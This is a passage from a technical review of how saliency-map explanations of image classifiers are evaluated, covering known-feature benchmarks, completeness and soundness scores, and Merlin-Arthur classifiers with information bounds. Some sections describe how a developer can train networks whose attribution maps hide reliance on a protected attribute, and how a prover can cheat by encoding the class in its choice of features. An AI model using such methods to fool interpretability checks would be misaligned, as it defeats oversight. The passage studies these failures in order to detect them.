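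### A test with known relevant features

An evaluator could tell them apart if the features that the network relies on were known in advance. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) built a benchmark where these features are known. Their images contain up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. In one version of the labeling rule, an image is positive only if both boxes are present, and the letter doesn't affect the label.

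A network might learn a different rule from the one intended, an objection Jang and colleagues raise to synthetic data in general. To check for this, Kim and colleagues test the trained network on new images of every combination of objects, including images that differ in just one object. If accuracy is close to perfect on all of them, the network is following the intended rule, at least for images like these.

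They then measured how much of each map's total score fell on the relevant objects. When the label depended on one object, most methods placed more than half of the score on that object on average, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad did not. When the label depended on a combination of objects, the methods did much worse. Only one method succeeded on every combination of objects, and it did so for just one of the five rules of this kind. Adding irrelevant objects also drew part of the score away from the relevant one, even though the network's rule had not changed.

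An evaluator could use the same images to test the masking operators, by checking whether AIM, interpolation and zeroing each rank a map that highlights exactly the relevant objects above maps that highlight the wrong ones. Since a program draws the images, it can also draw the same scene without the box. The evaluator can then compare the drop that each operator produces with the true effect of removing the box.

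On a plain black background, setting a white box to zero removes it perfectly and leaves an image like those in the training set, which would give zeroing an unfair advantage. Kim and colleagues also made versions with photographs of baseball stadiums behind the objects, and these would be a fairer choice. The labels never depend on the stadium, so if adversarial values there change the prediction more than adversarial values in the box do, AIM is measuring the network's weak points rather than the evidence it normally uses. Hsieh and colleagues list controlled tests with known relevant features as future work.

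## Masks that support a wrong label

The adversary in Robustness-S and AIM chooses pixel values. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues, 2022) instead varies which pixels the mask shows and fills the rest with grey.

Insertion tests rest on the inference that if the top-ranked pixels are enough for the network to repeat its prediction, those pixels must have caused it. Gupta and colleagues object that this inference is weak if another mask of the same image makes the network confidently predict a wrong label.

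Some CIFAR-10 images have masks that support a wrong label. On one image, the network gave "ship" a probability of at least 0.99 and "cat" at most 0.00001. A mask made to support "ship" had an insertion score of 0.94, and a mask made to support "cat" raised the score for "cat" to 0.18. On a picture of a bird, the scores were 0.90 for "bird" and 0.71 for "frog", although the network had also given "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. Someone shown only the frog mask would have thought it a fairly good explanation.

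A mask can support a wrong label by hiding the pixels that count against that label, or by giving the grey region a shape that the network responds to. The score doesn't show which of these happened.

### Completeness and soundness

Gupta and colleagues borrow the terms "completeness" and "soundness" from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove any false one. Here the statement is "the network gives image x the label a", its degree of truth is the network's original probability f(x, a), and its proof is the saliency map m. The saliency method therefore has to return a map for any label the evaluator asks about, not only the predicted one.

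The strength of the proof is g(x, a, m), the map's insertion score for label a on a grey canvas. For numbers α and β up to 1, the method is

- α-complete on this image and label if g ≥ α · f,
- β-sound if g ≤ f / β.

With both numbers close to 1, the insertion score has to stay close to the original probability. The ordinary insertion test only asks for a high score on the predicted label. (In work on integrated gradients, "completeness" instead means that the scores add up to the change in output.)

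Turned into scores, the two conditions become

α(x, a) = min{ max(g, ε₁) / f, 1 },

β(x, a) = min{ max(f, ε₂) / g, 1 }.

The small thresholds ε₁ and ε₂ stop labels with negligible probability from dominating the result. For each image, the evaluator takes the lowest completeness and the lowest soundness over all labels, then averages each over the images. The "worst case" is therefore over labels only, and a few images with very low scores can have little effect on the averages.

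Soundness depends heavily on the threshold ε₂, so a score means little without it. The frog mask scores 0.001/0.71 ≈ 0.0014 with the threshold Gupta and colleagues used for their main experiment, but 0.1/0.71 ≈ 0.14 with the one they used for CIFAR-10.

### The desk example

For one ImageNet photograph, the network gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Gupta and colleagues compare three methods on these two labels, with both thresholds set to zero. Two are versions of their own mask search, one with a stronger smoothness penalty than the other. The third is a masker, a network trained to produce masks, from *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020).

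| | Smoother mask | Lightly smoothed mask | Masker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion score, "desk" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Insertion score, "desktop computer" | 0.15 | 0.29 | about 0.08 |
| Worst-case completeness | 0.97 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Worst-case soundness | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |

The lightly smoothed mask has the best insertion score for "desk". But the same method produces a mask that scores 0.29 for "desktop computer", more than twice the network's original 0.13, so its soundness is 0.13/0.29 ≈ 0.44. The smoother version scores only 0.15 and has a soundness of about 0.89 (0.87 from the rounded figures). The masker's scores for both labels are lower than the network's original scores.

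Soundness also falls when a mask makes the network too confident in its own prediction. The lightly smoothed mask loses a little soundness because it raises "desk" from 0.67 to 0.70. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives a good reason for this penalty. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of readmission at 55% from notes that include "denies chest pain". A map computed for "readmission" may hide the word "denies", because it counts against that label, and so make the chance appear to be 80%. Under Gupta and colleagues' definition, the soundness of that one mask would be 0.55/0.80 ≈ 0.69.

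The low score of 0.44 is harder to interpret. A photograph that gets both labels probably shows a computer on a desk. A mask that shows the computer and hides the desk should raise the probability of "desktop computer", because the two labels compete for probability and the mask has hidden the evidence for the other one. Soundness would then fall even though the evidence for "desktop computer" is real.

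Gupta and colleagues show photographs containing both elephants and zebras, where the network may be confident of only one animal, and count it as a strength that their method finds a sensible mask for each. Suppose the network gives "zebra" 0.04 for the whole photograph and 0.50 for the zebra mask. The mask's soundness is then 0.08, although it is exactly the mask they want. They leave images with several correct labels as an open question, so a low soundness score is clear evidence against a method only when the object the mask supports isn't in the picture.

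### How smoothness helps

To find a mask M for label a, Gupta and colleagues paste the selected pixels onto random training images x̄ and minimise

E[−log f(M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ x̄, a)] + λ_TV · TV(M) + λ₁ · ‖M‖₁.

The first term is small if the network outputs label a whatever the other image shows. The middle term penalises ragged masks through TV(M), the mask's total variation. The last term keeps the mask small. They also search for a coarse 56 × 56 mask and upsample it to 224 × 224 pixels.

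Fong and Vedaldi (2017) had already adopted both devices in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, because their search kept finding masks that exploited quirks of the network. In one case, the search was supposed to delete a pole but instead introduced sharp patterns into the sky. Fong and Vedaldi reasoned that simple, regular masks can't exploit such quirks as easily. Later researchers often defended smoothness on the grounds that the masks looked natural, which isn't evidence about the network. Soundness is a better justification because an evaluator can measure it.

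Gupta and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 and 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In the table, "blur-based search" is the method of Fong and Vedaldi, and "centred blob" is a map that ranks pixels by distance from the middle of the image.

| | Insertion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mask search | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Without upsampling | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
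| Weaker smoothness penalty | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Grey fill during the search | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Masker | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Blur-based search | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Centred blob | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Upsampling lowers completeness by 0.02 and raises soundness by 0.26, and the stronger smoothness penalty lowers completeness by 0.03 and raises soundness by 0.19. An evaluator who looked only at the insertion score would have dropped both.

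The imbalance probably arises because right and wrong labels need different kinds of mask. Evidence for the right label usually fills a connected region, the object, which a smooth mask can cover. Most images have no such region for a wrong label, so the search has to assemble support from scattered pixels or sharp grey outlines, and the smoothness penalty is high for such masks. Upsampling rules out many of them, because it cuts the number of adjustable values from 50,176 to 3,136.

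Smooth masks can still support a wrong label, though. The search that produced the ship and bird examples already had a smoothness penalty, and the blur-based search uses both devices but has a soundness of only 0.60.

Completeness also fell further with a ResNet-18 on the full ImageNet. The unsmoothed search had a completeness of 0.97 and a soundness of 0.19. Adding both devices raised soundness to 0.75 but lowered completeness to 0.71, which isn't a small drop. These scores aren't comparable with the Imagenette ones, because this experiment checked only the two most probable labels and used different thresholds.

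When the evaluators checked every label, the results were worst on CIFAR-10. Without a smoothness penalty, completeness was 0.99 and soundness was 0.10. This is the lowest soundness possible, because the threshold ε₂ was 0.1 and an insertion score can't exceed 1. So for almost every image, the search found a mask that raised some wrong label nearly to certainty. The insertion score here covered only masks that show 20% to 60% of the pixels. The strongest penalty lowered completeness to 0.80 and raised soundness to only 0.19, which corresponds to a typical wrong-label score of about one half. The small image size may be part of the problem, because a coarse shape in a 32 × 32 mask isn't much larger than a single pixel.

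### The theorem on intervals

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a smoothness constraint can help in a linear model, where no input looks more natural than another. The model predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Hiding a feature sets it to zero, and a set of visible features supports a label if the sum of their contributions wᵢxᵢ has that label's sign.

Soundness is impossible without a constraint, because a mask that shows only the features with negative contributions supports the negative label even when the full sum is clearly positive.

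Now shuffle the features at random and allow only masks that show one unbroken run of them, an interval. In one dimension, this is the smoothest mask possible apart from showing everything or nothing. Let γ be the margin, the least amount by which the sum favours the right label after scaling, and assume that no single feature dominates. For any small failure probability δ,

- an interval whose length is at least a constant times (1/γ²) log(1/δ) supports the right label with probability at least 1 − δ,
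- at a length of at least a constant times (1/γ²) log(d/δ), no interval supports the wrong label, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

After the shuffle, an interval is a random sample of the features, and the average of a large sample is close to the overall average, which has the right sign. The extra log d in the second line comes from ruling out every interval at once.

Suppose 10,000 features are in random order, with 6,000 contributing +1 and 4,000 contributing −1. If a mask can include any 900 features, it can consist entirely of negative ones and sum to −900. An interval of 900 has an expected sum of +180 and a standard deviation of about 28, so a negative sum would be more than six standard deviations below the mean. Even among the roughly 9,000 possible intervals, there is almost no chance of finding one. Restricting masks to intervals doesn't prevent negative sums when the intervals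 are short, since about 15% of intervals of length 25 have one.

The proof relies heavily on shuffling the features, but photographs are masked with their pixels in place. If the 4,000 negative features were adjacent, an interval of 900 among them would support the wrong label with certainty. In a real image they may well be adjacent, as the zebra's pixels are. The theorem explains why a smoothness constraint blocks support assembled from scattered features, which fits the Imagenette results, but it doesn't cover support that comes from a second object.

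### Returning one mask for every label

The masker has the same soundness as the default search, 0.84, but achieves it without receiving a label. It therefore returns the same mask whichever label the evaluator asks about.

This makes high soundness easy to achieve. The network's probabilities for any one masked image add up to 1 over all the labels, so the insertion scores of a single map do too. If the map scores 0.84 for the right label, the wrong labels together get 0.16. Scores from separate maps can total more than 1, as in the bird image, where "bird" and "frog" add up to 1.61.

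Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating" and tried it with their own method, returning the mask for the correct label every time. Soundness rose a lot. Completeness didn't fall, because the threshold ε₁ excludes any label with a probability below 0.01, which on many images leaves only the predicted one.

The check for this uses only images on which the second most likely label has a probability of at least 0.01, and takes the worst completeness over only the incorrect labels. Suppose the network gives "elephant" 0.90 and "zebra" 0.08. If a mask made for the elephant hides the zebra and leaves "zebra" with a score of 0.01, the mask's completeness for "zebra" is 0.01/0.08 ≈ 0.13. Both the masker and the deliberately cheating version did badly on this check.

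Phang and colleagues withhold the label on purpose, since people often want an explanation when nobody knows the right answer, so "cheating" is too harsh a word. They also trained the version used here against a changing pool of classifiers, and warn that it "may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier". Its good scores are therefore a little surprising, and its failures are only weak evidence against the method.

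Jethani and colleagues recommend a single map per image. They prove that a map computed for the true label can make that label easier to predict than the full input does, and that a map that doesn't depend on a chosen class can't do so on average. They therefore look for features that keep the probabilities of all the labels close to their original values. A map that did this would be complete and sound for every label, and would also pass the check on incorrect labels. The check catches maps that neglect the less likely labels, but a method doesn't necessarily fail it by returning only one map.

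A method can still pass the check by aiming directly for the original probability, since that is the ideal insertion score. The method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) searches for the smallest mask that keeps the network's output close to its original value, instead of pushing it as high as possible. If a wrong label's probability starts near zero, an almost empty mask would usually keep it there, so the method would probably look sound without having searched for evidence of that label.

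Their published comparisons measure the probability of the target class. With 10% of the pixels visible and the rest interpolated as in ROAD, one vision transformer gave that class an average probability of 74.2% using their masks, against 56.4% using the next best method. The lead is large, but it doesn't show whether a different 10% of the same image could support another label equally well.

### The fill is still grey

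Completeness and soundness both use the insertion test's masking operator, which fills hidden pixels with grey. Gupta and colleagues remark that trained networks mostly continue to work well on masked images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues found otherwise when they blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", whichever patches they hid. With a quarter of the image hidden, its predictions had little to do with the content. With a vision transformer, leaving the patches out of the input removed most of the problem.

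The fill can therefore support a wrong label. Imagenette has no maze or crossword class, so a soundness test on its ten labels would miss the labels that Jain and colleagues saw.

The fill can also make a good mask look incomplete. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. A map that ranked the tumour first would get a poor completeness score for "tumor", and "healthy" would seem to have support. The authors reduce this bias by fitting a linear correction to the network's outputs on masked inputs. An evaluator could apply the same correction before measuring soundness, but the scores would then describe the corrected model.

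The grey fill only partly explains the low soundness. Gupta and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on the two most probable labels and filled the hidden pixels from other images. Without a smoothness penalty, completeness fell from 0.92 to 0.86 and soundness rose from 0.17 to 0.20. With the strongest penalty, completeness fell from 0.77 to 0.70 and soundness rose from 0.57 to 0.62. The strongest penalty raised soundness by about 0.4 under both fills.

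The search that used grey scored lower on the grey insertion test than the search that used random images, 0.65 against 0.74, although a map usually does best under the fill it was made for. Gupta and colleagues suggest that competing with a second image is a harder task and so produces better masks.

### Only the masks that the method returns

Gradient times input has a soundness of 0.80, far above the 0.58 of the mask search without upsampling. Both were applied to the same network and images, so the same misleading masks existed in both cases. The mask search found more of them because it searches for such masks, while gradient times input is poor at supporting any label, as its completeness of 0.56 indicates. Even random maps reach 0.69.

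Soundness in this sense describes only the maps a method produces, so a method can improve its score by searching less well. A high score doesn't mean that the image has no mask supporting a wrong label. It is most informative when completeness is also high, because high completeness shows that the method can find support where it exists. Even then, the evaluator has to request a map for every label, not just the likely ones.

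Gupta and colleagues present the two scores as a sanity check and warn against using them as proof that a saliency method is safe to deploy. A stronger test would have an independent adversary, rather than the method under evaluation, search for misleading features, as Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) do in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*.

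## A provable lower bound from competing feature selectors

Wäldchen and colleagues train the three players of a Merlin-Arthur classifier together. Arthur is a classifier that sees only part of each input and answers with a class or "don't know". Merlin chooses a part that should lead Arthur to the true class, while Morgana chooses one that should lead him to the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of them chose it. The names come from interactive proof systems in complexity theory, where a verifier must decide whether to accept a claim from an untrusted prover.

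Morgana is the independent adversary that Gupta and colleagues' test lacks. Arthur's failure rate on a test set gives a lower bound, in bits, on how much Merlin's choices reveal about the class. The paper calls each choice, with its positions and values together, a "feature". This section uses "selection" instead, to avoid confusion with a single pixel or word.

### Cheating without Morgana

Suppose the task is to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and every photograph shows both sea and sky, so neither distinguishes the classes. Merlin can still show Arthur the sea whenever there is a boat and the sky whenever there is an island. Arthur learns this code and classifies every photograph correctly. Jointly trained selectors such as L2X can learn the same encoding, and accuracy doesn't reveal it.

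Morgana breaks the code by showing Arthur the sky from a boat photograph, so that he answers "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to sea and sky, even when Merlin shows them, because he can't tell Merlin from Morgana. Merlin can then succeed only with selections that Morgana can't find in the other class, such as the boat itself.

Morgana also counters mask leakage. If Merlin signals a class by showing a particular black border pixel, she can show the same pixel in an image of any other class.

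Wäldchen and colleagues measured the cheating on the MNIST digits 1 to 5. They compared Arthur's uncertainty about the digit with that of an observer who knows that the image contains the selection but not that Merlin chose it. By Fano's inequality, if Arthur is wrong 5% of the time, his uncertainty is at most H_b(0.05) + 0.05 × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.39 bits, where H_b is the entropy of a two-way choice. If the observer's uncertainty were 1.5 bits, at least 1.1 bits of information would have come from Merlin's choice and not from the pixels.

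Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low as the masks shrank, although the selections became less informative. When Morgana took part and soundness was high, the measured cheating fell to zero and Arthur made more errors on small masks, as expected if a few pixels are not enough to identify a digit.

Arthur also has to judge each selection separately. In the debate format, he sees both players' selections at once, and Wäldchen and colleagues found a way for him and Merlin to cheat perfectly. Each input is a pair of numbers. One class contains (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and the other contains (3, 2), (5, 4) and so on. Apart from the ends of the list, each number in a given position occurs once in each class, so it gives no information about the class by itself. Merlin always shows the smaller number, and Arthur picks the matching pair with the larger total. For example, if Merlin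 shows a 2 in second place, Arthur picks (3, 2) over (1, 2). Morgana can't mislead him, because showing the other number only completes the pair.

### Average precision and the information bound

The theory assumes two classes and inputs whose class is never ambiguous. It uses two error rates, each taken for whichever class has the higher one:

- The completeness error ε_c is how often Arthur fails to name the true class from Merlin's selection. A "don't know" counts as a failure.
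- The soundness error ε_s is how often he names the wrong class from Morgana's selection. A "don't know" doesn't count as a failure.

Completeness and soundness are 1 minus these errors, so they are frequencies over many inputs. Gupta and colleagues used the same words for ratios of insertion scores.

The precision of a selection is the probability that another input containing it belongs to the same class as the input it came from. To contain it, an input must have the same values in the same positions. If the sea patch occurs equally often in both classes, its precision is ½. If no island photograph contains the boat, the boat's precision is 1. Averaging over inputs y gives Merlin's average precision,

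Pr(M) = E_y[ P_x( c(x) = c(y) | M(y) ⊆ x ) ],

where c is the class, M(y) is Merlin's selection from y, and M(y) ⊆ x means that x contains it.

For two classes, an observer who finds a selection with precision p is left with H_b(p) bits of uncertainty. The curve H_b is concave, so the average uncertainty can't exceed H_b of the average precision. It follows that

average information ≥ H(C) − H_b(Pr(M)).

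For two equally common classes and an average precision of 0.95, the lower bound is 1 − 0.29, or about 0.71 bits. The actual information can be higher. If half the selections have precision 1 and half have 0.9, the average is still 0.95, but the information is about 0.77 bits.

By Markov's inequality, an average precision of 0.95 guarantees a precision of at least 0.75 for at least 80% of the inputs, but the selections for the other 20% could be much less informative.

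"Information" here means the drop in uncertainty about the class when an input contains the selection, which differs from mutual information. Suppose a selection occurs in 1% of all inputs, always in the same one of two equally common classes. Finding it removes the full bit of uncertainty. But the mutual information between its presence and the class is only about 0.01 bits, because it is absent from 99% of inputs, and its absence barely changes the odds of either class. The larger number suits an explanation better, since Merlin always shows a selection that is present.

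Precision is hard to measure by looking for other inputs that contain the same selection, because a selection large enough to identify the class rarely occurs twice in a dataset of photographs. The theorems instead derive precision from Arthur's errors.

### The min-max theorem

Arthur fails on an input if Merlin's selection doesn't lead him to the true class or if some selection by Morgana leads him to the wrong one. Let ε_M be the share of inputs on which he fails when he plays as well as possible against a perfect Morgana. By the theorem, Merlin's average precision is exactly 1 on some set containing at least a 1 − ε_M share of the data, so his selections completely determine the class within that set.

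The proof first discards every input on which Arthur fails. Suppose two of the remaining inputs, x and y, belong to different classes, but x contains Merlin's selection from y. Arthur names y's class when he sees that selection, because he doesn't fail on y. Morgana could therefore show him the same selection from x and lead him to the wrong class. Then he would fail on x, which contradicts the assumption that x remained.

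The argument doesn't depend on how Merlin chooses features. He can be a trained network, a search procedure or a person. An existing saliency method can therefore take his role, for example by showing the 20 top-ranked pixels. The argument still holds if the method is poor, but ε_M will be large. An evaluator doesn't have to find the best Arthur, because the argument also works for an imperfect one if his failure rate replaces ε_M.

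Morgana does have to be perfect. For tables with few columns, she can try every possible selection. The census dataset in one of the paper's experiments originally had 14 columns, and there are 3,432 ways to choose seven of them. An image has far too many possible selections to try them all.

### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues use a dataset of 14 images to show why the guarantee leaves out part of the data. In one class, six images each contain a different fish, and a seventh contains six different fruits. In the other class, six images each contain one of those fruits, and a seventh contains all six fish.

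Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever he can, and Arthur guesses the class that matches. They fail only on the two crowded images, so the error is 2/14 = 1/7. However, each fish and each fruit occurs in exactly one image of each class, so every selection has a precision of 0.5 and by itself provides 0 bits of information about the class.

The two crowded images contain every uninformative overlap in the dataset. Without them, each fish and each fruit occurs in only one class, and the theorem's guarantee holds for the remaining 12 images.

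*Asymmetric feature correlation*, written κ, measures how far a dataset allows this. A given fish occurs in one of the six first-class images that contain fish, and in the only second-class image that does. The ratio of the second frequency to the first is 1 ÷ ⅙ = 6. In general, κ averages such ratios over the inputs that contain a selection from some set, then takes the largest average across sets and classes.

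With n fish and n fruits instead of six, κ is n and the error is 1/(n + 1). The error can therefore be arbitrarily small while the precision stays at 0.5. A low error rate doesn't guarantee informative selections on the whole dataset unless κ is also limited.

### Imperfect players

The paper's second main theorem allows all three players to make mistakes and covers the whole dataset:

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B).

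B is the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one, and it equals 1 for balanced data. The relative success rate α compares how often Morgana and Merlin convince Arthur, counting only inputs that contain a selection Merlin uses to convince him of some class. For each class, Morgana's rate of convincing Arthur when that class is wrong is divided by Merlin's rate when it is right, and α is the lower of the two ratios. For example, if Merlin succeeds on 90% of such inputs and Morgana on 18%, α is 0.2.

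Morgana therefore only needs to find the misleading selections that Merlin also uses, about as often as he does. If she is weaker, the measured soundness error is too low, and dividing it by α corrects for this.

The correction matters a great deal. With balanced classes and errors of 5% each, the guarantees are as follows:

| κ/α | Average precision at least | Information at least |
|---|---|---|
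| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.31 bits |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.03 bits |
| 20 | 0.44 | none |

A lower bound on precision that is below 0.5 does not guarantee any information for balanced classes, because the true precision could be exactly 0.5. Even with κ/α = 1, both errors must be at most 2.5% to guarantee a precision of 0.95 and the corresponding 0.71 bits of information.

Sampling error lowers the guarantee further. With 5,000 test inputs per class and 95% confidence, the paper's formula adds about 2.1 percentage points to each error, so test errors of 2.5% guarantee about 0.56 bits instead of 0.71. The paper also includes a term for the difference between the test data and the real world, but an evaluator usually can't calculate that term.

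Nobody knows κ or α for a real image dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the largest number of selections possible from any one input. If Merlin can show only an 8 × 8 pixel square from a 28 × 28 image, there are 441 possible selections. With κ = 441, α = 1 and a completeness error of 1%, the soundness error would have to be below about 1 in 4,500 to guarantee a precision of 0.9. If Merlin can show any 64 pixels, there are about 10⁹⁵ possible selections, and the bound is too loose to be useful. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore assume that κ and α are both of moderate size.

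For α, they think this is realistic if Morgana's search is at least as powerful as Merlin's, but construct an exception. In one class, each image has a few non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number. Each of these images has a partner in the other class that contains the same pixels among many others. Merlin can easily select all the non-zero pixels of the sparse image. To copy him, Morgana would have to find pixels with the right sum in the partner image. This is the subset sum problem, which can take an impractically long time to solve. Arthur can then be right every time even though Merlin's selections are uninformative.

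Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, argues that a cheating Merlin couldn't easily exploit a high κ even if the dataset had one. He would have to find uninformative selections that all overlap in a few inputs of the other class, so that Morgana has few chances to use them. Wäldchen shows that this is at least as hard as finding the most densely connected group of a given size in a network. The exact problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Under a further conjecture, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to get within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the worst possible deception, where m is the number of possible selections.

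As Wäldchen warns, this result doesn't yet rule out deception. For a million selections, m^(1/8) is only about 5.6, so the proof is compatible with an efficient algorithm that always achieves about a sixth of the worst possible deception. Hardness results of this kind also concern the most difficult datasets, and a real dataset may be easier to exploit.

### Comparing the bound with measured precision

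Wäldchen and colleagues could check the bound directly on MNIST because its images are simple enough that different ones sometimes share the same small set of pixel values. They trained the game on two pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, and varied the number of pixels that Merlin and Morgana could show. For each of Merlin's selections, they looked for other images that contained it. One selection from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16, all of them 2s.

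The calculated lower bound stayed below the measured precision in every setting. It was close to the measured value for large masks but fell sharply for small ones. With few pixels, Arthur tended to stop recognising one digit but not the other. The theorem uses the worse of the two classes, so the bound drops even when the selections for the other digit are still good.

The limit also depended on how Merlin and Morgana searched for features. It was closest to the measured precision when both used the same method, either a separate optimisation for each image or a trained network that outputs a mask. It was too far below the measured precision when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana an optimiser, because only Morgana could adapt to each test image.

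Wäldchen and colleagues take the results as evidence that κ and α are moderate on this data, and the results are at least consistent with that. But the close agreement for large masks may be partly automatic, because a selection that occurs in only one image has a precision of 1 by definition, and large selections are less likely to recur. Small masks give the informative comparisons, because several images share a selection, but the bound is loose for them.

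### Trying to hide a feature

Another experiment tested whether a dishonest developer could hide what a classifier relies on. Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur on census records to accept only men, and allowed Merlin to show a single column. They removed marital status and relationship because both correlate strongly with sex. They then penalized Merlin during training for showing the sex column.

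- Without a soundness requirement or a penalty, Merlin showed the sex column.
- With a penalty of 3.5 and still no soundness requirement, he showed education for men and working hours for women. Arthur could read the applicant's sex from the choice of column.
- When the researchers also required a soundness of at least 90%, the same penalty no longer worked, and he went back to showing sex.
- A penalty of 10 made him hide it, but Arthur's accuracy dropped to 45%.

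Wäldchen and colleagues describe 45% as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination stops. Whether it does depends on how often Arthur says "don't know". If he names the right sex for 45% of applicants and abstains on most of the others, he is still discriminating against many people.

For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same task with a penalty for high saliency on the sex column, separately for each of six saliency methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Each network was about 98% accurate, and its map gave sex little weight. A network without access to the column reached only 75%, so the manipulated networks must have used it. This is strong evidence that a developer can deliberately make these maps misleading.

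The game didn't prevent every substitute. With marital status and relationship back in the data, Arthur still reached a completeness of 71% under the penalty of 10 and the soundness requirement, mostly through the relationship column. This is consistent with the theory, because a value such as "husband" does reveal a person's sex. The bound ensures that the column shown is informative, but people have to decide whether using it is acceptable.

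### Information about the class, not an existing network's reasons

The bound applies to what Merlin's selections reveal about the true class. It doesn't show which features an existing network used to make its prediction.

Take the 90% feature X₁ and its exact copy X₂ from the opening section, and suppose an existing network uses only X₁. A saliency map that highlights X₁ is faithful and one that highlights X₂ is not. If each map takes the role of Merlin, the two get the same average precision, because the copies carry the same information. (The proofs would first have to allow labels with noise, but the symmetry holds anyway.)

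The theorems hold for any rule that assigns each input to one of two classes, so an evaluator could replace the true labels with the network's predictions. As with EVAL-X, that still wouldn't separate X₁ from X₂.

Most existing networks are poorly suited to play Arthur themselves, because they have no "don't know" option and have never trained against Morgana. If Morgana could choose features as freely as the unsmoothed mask search that Gupta and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, the soundness error would be close to 100%, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. In a Merlin-Arthur classifier, the developers build the explanation in from the start, because Arthur sees only Merlin's selection and can't have used anything else in the input. The only other thing he knows is that someone chose this selection, and soundness limits how much that can help him.

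The game can also give misleading results when the dataset is biased. If nearly all the boat photographs in a dataset show water and few others do, water is a precise selection for "boat", and Morgana can rarely use it to fool the classifier. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that a selection from a successful game is, with high probability, either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the dataset. Someone who looks at the selections and is surprised to see water would therefore have reason to suspect the dataset, but the problem can't be detected from the scores alone.

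### More classes and larger images

The original experiments used small images and at most five classes. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) found that the game works poorly with pixels on larger problems, so they used concepts instead. For photographs, the pretrained network CLIP scores how well each image matches thousands of short text descriptions. Merlin and Morgana then each choose 32 of these scores to show to Arthur.

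The table compares the two versions on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of tiny photographs), ImageNet, and CLEVR-Hans3 (three classes of computer-generated scenes). For CLEVR-Hans3, the concepts come from a network that describes each object in the scene.

| | CLEVR-Hans3 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, accuracy | 97.9% | 81.5% | 76.0% |
| Pixels, completeness | 96.6% | 15.3% | 35.1% |
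| Pixels, soundness | 99.99% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Concepts, completeness | 98.9% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| Concepts, soundness | 100% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The pixel version on CIFAR-100 shows why soundness means little by itself. Its Arthur names the right class from Merlin's selection only 15% of the time, and an Arthur who always answers "don't know" would have perfect soundness.

The comparison favours concepts because CLIP calculates every concept score from the whole image, while the pixel version could show only 32 of the 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 of about 50,000 on ImageNet. A high score for "grass" may partly reflect the cow standing on it, so a selection of 32 concepts doesn't tell the user which pixels mattered. The explanation is in terms of CLIP's descriptions, so it can't be better than they are.

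Turan and colleagues extend the theory to many classes by asking a separate yes-or-no question for each, such as "goldfish or not". They don't calculate a bound in bits because they can't measure precision. CLIP's scores are continuous, so two images almost never have exactly the same values for the chosen concepts.

Splitting the task into yes-or-no questions also makes the guarantee very weak. With 1,000 equally common classes, the answer to "goldfish or not" has an entropy of 0.011 bits, because it is nearly always no. The average precision would have to exceed 0.999 for the bound to be above zero, but the theorem subtracts the whole completeness error from the precision, and this error averages 33% on ImageNet. High completeness and soundness are still useful evidence about such a classifier, but they aren't a guarantee in bits.

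The same researchers tested whether the game discourages shortcuts. In one version of CLEVR-Hans3, the training scenes contain a misleading pattern that is absent from the test scenes. When every training scene followed the pattern, the concept game reached 94.2% on the test scenes, slightly below the 95.0% of an ordinary non-linear classifier that used the same concepts. When 1% of the training scenes broke the pattern, the game reached 97.1% and the ordinary classifier 94.8%. Morgana seems to help once the training data contains a few counterexamples. Without them, the shortcut is informative within the training data, so the game provides no incentive to avoid it.

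### Language models that answer from documents

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is the language model, and a saliency method called AtMan plays both Merlin and Morgana. AtMan hides one word or sentence at a time from the model's attention and records how the probability of the correct answer changes. Merlin then hides the least useful parts of the document, and Morgana hides the most useful ones.

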